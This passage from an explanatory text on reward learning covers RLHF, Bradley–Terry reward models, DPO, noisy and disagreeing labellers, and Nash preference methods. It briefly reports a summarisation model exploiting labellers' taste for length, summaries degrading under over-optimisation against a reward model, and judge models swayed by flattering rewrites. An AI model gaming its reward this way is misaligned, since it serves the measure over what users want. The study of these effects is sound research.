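In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection to a paper by Sutton and three colleagues, which argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach some sensible compromises. Suppose one chatbot scores 10 for warmth and 0 for accuracy, a second scores 0 for warmth and 10 for accuracy, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third chatbot always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. No weights select the third chatbot, even if it is the only one anybody would want to use.

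Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several separate rewards, then some fixed weighted sum of those rewards can too. So, except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward can't express rules such as "make the lowest expected score as high as possible".

These results count more against weighted sums than against single numbers in general. A judge who reads a whole conversation could report the lower of its two marks, which gives the chatbots 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced one wins. Skalse and Abate exclude a slightly different rule, which compares averages. That rule would favour a chatbot that alternated between the two extremes, because it would average 5 on both qualities, even though every conversation would be either cold or wrong. For conversations, marking each one as a whole seems closer to what people want. Only a strict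 order of priority, like the safety rule above, cannot be expressed by any single number.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They doubt that any single objective governs animal behaviour, because animals pursue food, water, rest and company, and value food more when hungry. But a reward can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state, so shifting priorities do not by themselves rule out a single numerical reward.

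The usual reply to the claim that some values are incomparable is that a system that must act trades them off anyway. A chatbot has to produce some answer, and if that answer is warmer than it is accurate, the chatbot has traded accuracy for warmth, whether or not anyone decided how to weigh them. The +1 and −1 construction shows that any fixed rule for choosing actions, including one that makes this trade-off, is optimal under some reward.

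This reply shows that training is possible even when values are incomparable, but not that the trade-off was correct or that anyone held the preference the reward implies. If a company forces a reader to choose between the thriller and the history of salt, she will pick one, and the training data will record a preference she didn't have. The objection is therefore right that the reward may not reflect a real preference. Keeping separate scores also has practical advantages. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a system with separate scores can hand an unfamiliar trade-off back to a person, and that engineers can see which objective lost out when something goes wrong.

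### Existence and design

The most serious theoretical obstacles to expressing "engaging" as a reward are gaps in people's preferences and the importance of context. Context is easier to handle because a scorer can read the whole conversation. If a person's preferences over whole conversations are coherent, some reward matches them.

Finding that reward is a separate problem. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds a Markov reward from preferences that meet all five conditions. It sorts the possible steps from worst to best and locates each break-even point by repeated halving. Its running time is modest relative to the number of possible steps, but a step for a chatbot may include a whole message from the user, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. The algorithm also needs someone to judge which outcomes are better, and a designer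 without a formula lacks those judgments.

The theorems establish when a reward exists, but not whether anyone can write it down. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward for survival does not help anyone build a reward that would produce that behaviour in a machine. Even a very simple reward can be hard to find, as the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues showed.

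## Learning a reward from comparisons

People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two outputs they prefer. The Microsoft researchers got the movement style they wanted from fifty such choices between clips. Many methods use the same idea on a larger scale by training a reward model on people's choices and using its scores as the reward. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

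### Why ask for a comparison

Scoring an output out of ten is hard, and choosing the better of two outputs can be easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better. Scores do seem to carry more information than a choice, and two scores can be turned into a choice afterwards.

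Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people judge items better by comparing them or by scoring them. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned each person either to score the items or to compare them in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison was faster and more accurate on all seven tasks. When people judged distances between cities, for example, the error rate was 17 per cent for comparisons and 46 per cent for scores.

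Comparisons had the smallest advantage over scores on the task closest to a subjective goal, rating advertising taglines for a product. Taglines have no right answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed instead of how often they made errors. The disagreement rate was 29 per cent for comparisons and 31 per cent for scores. Comparing was still faster, with a median time of 251 seconds against 342 for scoring. Because each comparison yields only one bit of information, Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their errors are rare enough to make up for that.

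Knox and Stone (2008) warned in *TAMER* that the rewards people give also change during training, because trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. They had human trainers reward a Tetris program move by move. The program learned to predict the trainer's reward and chose the move with the highest prediction. It ignored later rewards, on the assumption that trainers already take a move's consequences into account. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the four rival methods cleared five at most at that point, although the best of them reached 586,000 lines after 3,000 games.

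MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues measured this effect in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People whose dog had previously run straight through the forbidden squares rated the first step of this route +9.8 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50. People whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along rated the same step −18.3 on average.

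The researchers concluded that human feedback resembles an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update. They used it to teach a robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the same update to feedback of just −1, 0 or 1. So even a mark for a single action can contain a comparison with what the person has come to expect, and showing people two outputs makes that comparison explicit.

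These findings about human judges may not hold for language models. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge model's preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately. However, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that two judge models agreed with each other more often when comparing answers (87.7 per cent) than when scoring them separately (74.6 per cent). These results are compatible, since two models may agree because they share a bias towards confident prose.

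### The procedure

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned from example answers. It then goes as follows:

1. Sample pairs. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. Collect labels. A person picks the better answer, which makes the two answers a preference pair.
3. Fit a reward model. This is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
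4. Train the policy. An algorithm such as PPO or GRPO raises the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.
5. Collect fresh pairs from the improved policy, update the reward model and continue.

The reward model learns from pairs but scores each answer separately, so training takes less computation. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons, while scoring them takes 64 evaluations. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, combines pairwise training with separate scores for this reason. It also notes that a pairwise judge may give the opposite result when the order of the two candidates is switched, which would give the policy contradictory rewards.

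### The Bradley–Terry model

To get numbers from choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. The function σ turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent.

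Suppose people prefer draft A of a product demo to draft B 73 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If B beats C equally often, that gap is also about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2. The model then predicts that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore place many outputs on one scale. But the prediction can be wrong. If A beat C only 60 per cent of the time, no three rewards would fit all the results, and the fit would be even worse if C usually beat A, forming a cycle.

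A reward model has to find such gaps from individual labels. For a pair in which a person preferred output w to output l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the preferred output's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. Each label pushes r_w − r_l up with a gradient of size 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), so labels that the model already predicts well have little effect.

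Of 100 labels comparing A and B, 73 favour A and 27 favour B. When the reward gap is 1, each label for A contributes a gradient of 0.27 towards widening the gap, and each label for B contributes 0.73 towards narrowing it. Both totals are about 19.7, so they cancel and the gap stays at 1.

### What the scores mean

Only differences between rewards appear in the formula, so rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three drafts fit the labels as well as 101, 100 and 99. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the added constant, 100 here, can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an email therefore doesn't mean the poem is better. This does no harm in GRPO, which removes the constant by subtracting the average score for a prompt from the score of each answer to it.

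The scale of the rewards comes from how inconsistent the labels are. Shah and colleagues write the model with an explicit noise level s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / s)

Doubling every reward and doubling s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine both the rewards and s. Researchers usually set s to 1. Suppose attentive viewers choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2.2. If half of them then start answering at random, A's share falls to 70 per cent and the gap to 0.85, although neither draft has changed. If all the labels favour A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the formula sets no limit on the gap.

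A wide gap therefore shows that people agree, not that they care much about the difference. A typo that everyone notices could produce a wider gap than a choice of ending that some viewers love and others hate. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the gaps do reflect how much a person cares, because they come from the gambles she would accept.

### Backflips and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this approach could work with modern neural networks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the usual reward. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each, then picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't be compared. The researchers discarded the incomparable pairs, so people didn't have to state preferences they lacked. They also assumed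 that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the effect of any one careless label.

In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a behavior nobody had a formula for, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour. In the experiments with hired contractors, each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

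With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the standard robot tasks. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On *Qbert*, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers also tried collecting comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing *Pong* then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early play and scored later behaviour poorly. This is why the procedure includes step 5.

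OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summarization, where quality is a matter of judgement. About 80 contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, then trained the summarization model using PPO with a KL penalty on a million summaries. The contractors preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human summaries.

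OpenAI's contractors preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model to ones by Reddit users 70 per cent of the time. This was partly because the contractors tended to like longer summaries, and the model learned to write the longest it was allowed. After OpenAI controlled for length, the figure was 65 per cent. The model's news summaries were also good, although it had received no feedback on news articles. But training too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, and some became barely readable.

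In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and the trained model reflected this. For the new study, the researchers explained their definition of quality, answered labellers' questions and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. OpenAI also cautioned that the method doesn't settle whose idea of quality a model should be trained towards.

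Later work has changed most parts of the approach used in these two studies. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) adapts the Bradley–Terry loss to compare earlier and later moments of one episode, so a person can mark progress and mistakes in a single recording. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers at once and, as *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, treated each ranking as a set of pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the summarisation study with openly available models of several sizes.

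Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique before choosing an answer, so they can draw on a language model's ability to reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that with only two possible choices, a model can easily choose correctly after a bad critique, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques to teach a second model which points a critique should cover, and rewarded critiques that covered them. Combined with 48,000 pairs that had only preference labels, this method improved results on all seven of their benchmarks.

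### The KL penalty and the best policy under it

Step 4 of the procedure has an exact solution in theory. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, or reference. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from producing one high-scoring answer every time.

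The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting it into the objective leaves β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

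Suppose the reference is equally likely to produce any of the three demo drafts, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The best policies are:

| Draft | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| B | 0 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| C | −1 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Without a penalty, the best policy would produce A every time. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The scale of the rewards depends on how consistent the labels are, so the same β can constrain one policy more than another.

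### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used this result to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the rearranged formula, which expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it. That formula seems useless in practice because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels:

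P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log(π*(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π*(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

We can check this against the table. With β = 1, the best policy makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, and the reference makes them equally likely. The natural log of 2.7 is about 1, and σ(1) is 73 per cent, which is how often people preferred A to B.

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and minimises −log of this probability over the preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. In experiments with a simpler version that lacked this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

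DPO turns the whole procedure into a form of supervised learning that needs no reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

The derivation holds only if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices and training reaches the optimum. DPO is convenient, but a policy that learns from a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on the new kinds of answers it starts to write. The same lack of feedback caused the failure in *Pong*. Developers can collect new pairs and run DPO again, but people or a model must label them.

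### How well reward models predict readers' choices

Fiction is a good test of whether a reward model can learn a subjective goal. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. They kept a pair only if the preferred story was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because a reward model trained without this step strongly favoured longer stories. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

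| Method | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best language model with no special training (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| Generative reward model that reasons before choosing | 72% |
| Best Bradley–Terry and generative reward models | 78% |

The best Bradley–Terry model had only 8 billion parameters, so training on relevant comparisons made up for a large difference in size. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Upvotes are a rough measure of quality, since they also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation.

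Written reasoning made LitBench's reward models worse, but one reward model that reasons before choosing did well in another test. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of machine-written pieces and tried to remove differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Ordinary reward models chose the piece that trained annotators preferred only 52.7 per cent of the time, and language models not trained as judges did so 53.9 per cent of the time. The model that reasons first, a generative reward model, reached 81.8 per cent on the English pairs. The other two models of that type scored between 50 and 63 per cent, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high score.

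A reward model that is accurate on one kind of story may not be accurate on another. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five sets of pairs from other sources, mostly edited drafts and machine-written text. It scored 67 per cent on one set and between 47 and 54 per cent on the other four.

Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4 per cent of the time. The researchers take this better-than-chance result as support for the model, but a policy in training would write stories like these, so 56.4 per cent is probably a better guide than 78 per cent to the model's value as a reward. The reward model's errors may not fully explain the low figure, since readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in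 Large Language Models?* (2026) agreed with one another only 53.8 per cent of the time about closely matched stories.

A reward model can also be used to select stories without training a policy. *StoryAlign* (2026) generated 16 stories for each prompt and used different reward models to choose the best. The stories chosen by its own models, which were trained on story preferences, scored higher than those chosen by the others. However, the scores came from an automatic evaluation that was 94 per cent accurate on pairs of machine-written stories but only 54 per cent accurate when a person had written one of the two.

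## Noisy labels and judges who disagree

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and people often disagree about which answer is better. The contractors who labelled training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree 50 per cent of the time.

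How often judges agree depends on what they have to decide. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed 70 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 86 per cent about harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) reports agreement rates between 59.5 and 74.3 per cent across 11 categories of instruction. Agreement isn't always lowest for creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared stories, and each pair agreed between 76.8 and 84.8 per cent of the time.

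### Three explanations for the same labels

Suppose 100 viewers compare two drafts of a product demo, and 74 of them choose A. Any of these could explain the result:

- Random error: 90 viewers prefer A, but one label in five comes out the wrong way round because viewers get tired or click the wrong button.
- Systematic bias: the viewers' preferences split evenly, but the page always shows A first, and 48 viewers pick whatever comes first.
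- Real differences: 74 viewers prefer A, 26 prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake.

The reward model receives the same labels in each case, but the developer should respond differently. If the errors are random, the developer should apply a statistical correction or collect more labels. If the page is biased, the developer should fix it. If people really differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow.

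An agreement rate can't show whether people disagree because they make errors or because their preferences differ. If every pair of answers has a right choice and each person errs independently at rate ε, two people agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 73 per cent then implies an error rate of about 16 per cent. But two people would agree just as often if nobody made errors and 84 per cent of people preferred the same answer in each pair.

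It helps to ask the same person twice, swap the order of the answers, and record who gave each label. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues distinguish labellers who contradict themselves, labellers who disagree with one another, and labellers who disagree with the researchers. OpenAI met the last problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where its researchers agreed with hired labellers on only 46 per cent of summary comparisons. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Careless labelling can't fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time on a small subset of the tasks.

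### Random error

Suppose a share p of careful labels would favour A, and a random share ε of all labels come out reversed. A's observed share is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If 90% of judges prefer option A to option B and 20% of the labels are reversed at random, A's expected share of the labels falls to 74%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 24. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. At the 20% reversal rate, even a pair on which every judge agrees is expected to appear split 80 to 20.

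Several people can label each pair and take a vote. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. But this requires three labels per pair, and it discards minority opinions along with mistakes.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss instead. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as recorded, and L′ the loss with the winner and loser exchanged. Their corrected loss is

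[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is truly better, ε is 0.2, and the policy's implied reward for A is 1 higher than for B. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. The corrected losses are about −0.02 and 1.65. With four correct labels for every reversed one, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

The correction removes the bias, but noisy labels still require more data. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same bound as with noise-free labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels when ε is 0.2, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

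They tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews on 10,000 preference pairs, each with a 40 per cent chance of having its label reversed. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, matching DPO trained on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a common alternative that adds the two losses instead of subtracting one, averaged 0.83. The correction also helped on real conversations, where Llama-2-7b's improvement in win rate over its starting point rose from 45.8 to 51.2 per cent.

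The film-review test suited the correction because the researchers reversed every label with the same known probability. Real labels are probably wrong more often for close pairs, and their error rates are unknown, so for the conversations the researchers tried four values of ε and kept the best. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which instead changes how much weight each pair has. But *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a reversed label can still influence Dr. DPO when the model gives that label an extremely low probability of being correct.

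The same arithmetic applies to rewards from automatic checkers. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is J = 1 − a − b. Subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J restores the correct averages, 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.17. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel this rescaling, so researchers apply such corrections after that step.

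In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that random ones mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent. Corrections have brought modest gains with real checkers, between 1.2 and 2.8 points in one study, but they failed when the wrong labels weren't random and instead followed the model's own mistakes.

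### Bias that more labels can't remove

Judges use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the average score each annotator gave for aesthetics ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 to 10 per cent of items, and another to 81 per cent.

Comparisons remove this problem because the same judge sees both items. The aesthetic annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared items than when they scored them. Randomising the order of the items, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* did, turns a habit of choosing the first item into random error. Neither method helps if all the judges prefer long answers or a confident tone.

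Detecting a shared bias takes information from outside the training labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of this for automatic checkers, showing that the rewards and answers seen during training are not, in general, enough to identify the wrong answers a checker accepts. They propose auditing some answers with separate feedback about correctness. A company could similarly have a few trusted judges examine a sample of its demos at length, although for a subjective goal those judges may disagree too.

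### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. They first practised together for 90 minutes, and they used detailed five-point scales for eight qualities. Even so, only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reported similarly low reliability among experts rating AI counselling sessions.

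The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about whether responses were open enough about the chatbot's limits. One gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help.

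Averaging these ratings gives about 3, a score that matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that training methods should preserve expert disagreement. Their study had only three raters. Comparing responses instead of rating them would have removed any constant difference in strictness, but not the psychiatrists' disagreement about what a good response contains.

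Whether the strict psychiatrist is biased or has different values depends on what you think a chatbot should do for its users. Statistics can show that she rates consistently, but they can't show that her standard is right.

### What comparisons leave out

When people really differ, comparisons show which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose a company is choosing between two ways for a chatbot to answer a question:

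| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for A | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Strong preference for B | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model gives it the higher reward and the policy learns to produce it, even though B's average benefit is more than six times A's. The labels would be the same if the second group valued B at only 1, so no method could recover the average benefits from these labels alone.

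Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't in the reward model's input. This can include a labeller's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

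It isn't obvious that the company should choose B. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, each person's utility scale has arbitrary units, so weighing 10 for her against 1 for him requires a further judgement about how to compare their scales. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average benefit is one reasonable standard, but a company that trains on comparisons should know that it may not be following that standard.

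What such a company follows instead is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by their average share of wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three outputs A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
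|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, A would have won. The reward for an output therefore depends on which other outputs the data include, and these change as the policy improves. People can also gain by lying. If the larger group falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

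The Borda count ranks outputs in the same order as their average benefit when hidden context affects every output in the same way, as simple random noise would. It goes wrong when some outputs divide people more than others.

To find those outputs, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model predict a range of values for each output instead of a single number. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

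Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts both numbers to fit the labels. A large spread suggests that people's judgements of an output depend on something the model can't see.

They tested this on Anthropic's conversation data, in which half the labels reflect which answer is more helpful and half reflect which is less harmful. They hid which labels were which. The outputs themselves explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference.

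The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of their model that spreads probability over a fixed set of values did so 32.1 per cent of the time when they used its average prediction. This fell to 13.4 per cent when they used the low end of its predicted range, while its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2 per cent.

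The researchers tested these reward models but did not train policies on them. For goals such as "engaging", using the low end of the range is also a drawback because it favours answers that nobody dislikes, so a story that half its readers love and half hate would lose to a bland one. A range can also show that people disagree without showing that one group cares ten times as much as the other.

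### Cycles and policies that no rival beats

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three judges rank three drafts from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each draft wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although the judges split two to one on each.

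Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts how often people would prefer the first. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest rival π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is called a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time on average. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two times out of three to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each of the three drafts equally often wins half the time on average against any rival.

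During training, the policy writes one answer and a rival, a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes another. The reward is the predicted probability that the policy's answer wins, minus one half, with a KL penalty. On a summarisation task, a large language model judge preferred the best version of this method to standard RLHF 59.8 per cent of the time, and a version that always played against itself 48.9 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't quite fair, because the two approaches used different trained models of people's preferences.

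Self-play preference optimisation, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, pursues the same goal with a simpler update. In each round, the policy competes against its own previous version, and the update aims for

log(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − 1/2)

where η sets the step size. Suppose the policy currently writes A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Against this mixture, A wins 51.7 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 53.3 per cent. C therefore gains the most, because it beats the draft that the policy writes most often.

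Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. After adjustment for length, the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo 38.8 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test, which was more than 11 points better than before training. Among later variants, *S-SPPO* (2026) reports 41.0 per cent from a Llama-3-8B model, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from having each policy compete against several opponents.

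Better handling of cycles may not explain these gains. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented a related method, Direct Nash Optimization. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent. But in the practical version of the method, an annotator scores each answer separately, and separate scores can't form a cycle. Removing a stronger model's example answers, which are unrelated to cycles, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, as did other changes. GPT-4o also served as both teacher and judge, which may have inflated the results.

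There is better evidence that modelling pairs directly is useful. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compared the two kinds of preference model within the same training methods, and the more general kind produced higher win rates. This doesn't establish how often people's preferences form cycles, or how much harm a Bradley–Terry model does when they do.

A Nash policy also doesn't help a minority with strong preferences. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), if one answer strictly beats every other by majority, the corresponding voting rule always chooses it. In both 60–40 examples above, that answer is A. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy picks its answers at random, so a reader who loves thrillers still gets one only a third of the time.

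### Separate rewards for different people

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an input, or keeps some parameters for each user, so it can give the same answer different rewards for different people. In the first 60–40 example, giving each group what it prefers produces an average benefit of 4.6, compared with 0.6 if everyone gets A and 4 if everyone gets B. The company doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels, because it doesn't have to weigh one person's preference against another's.

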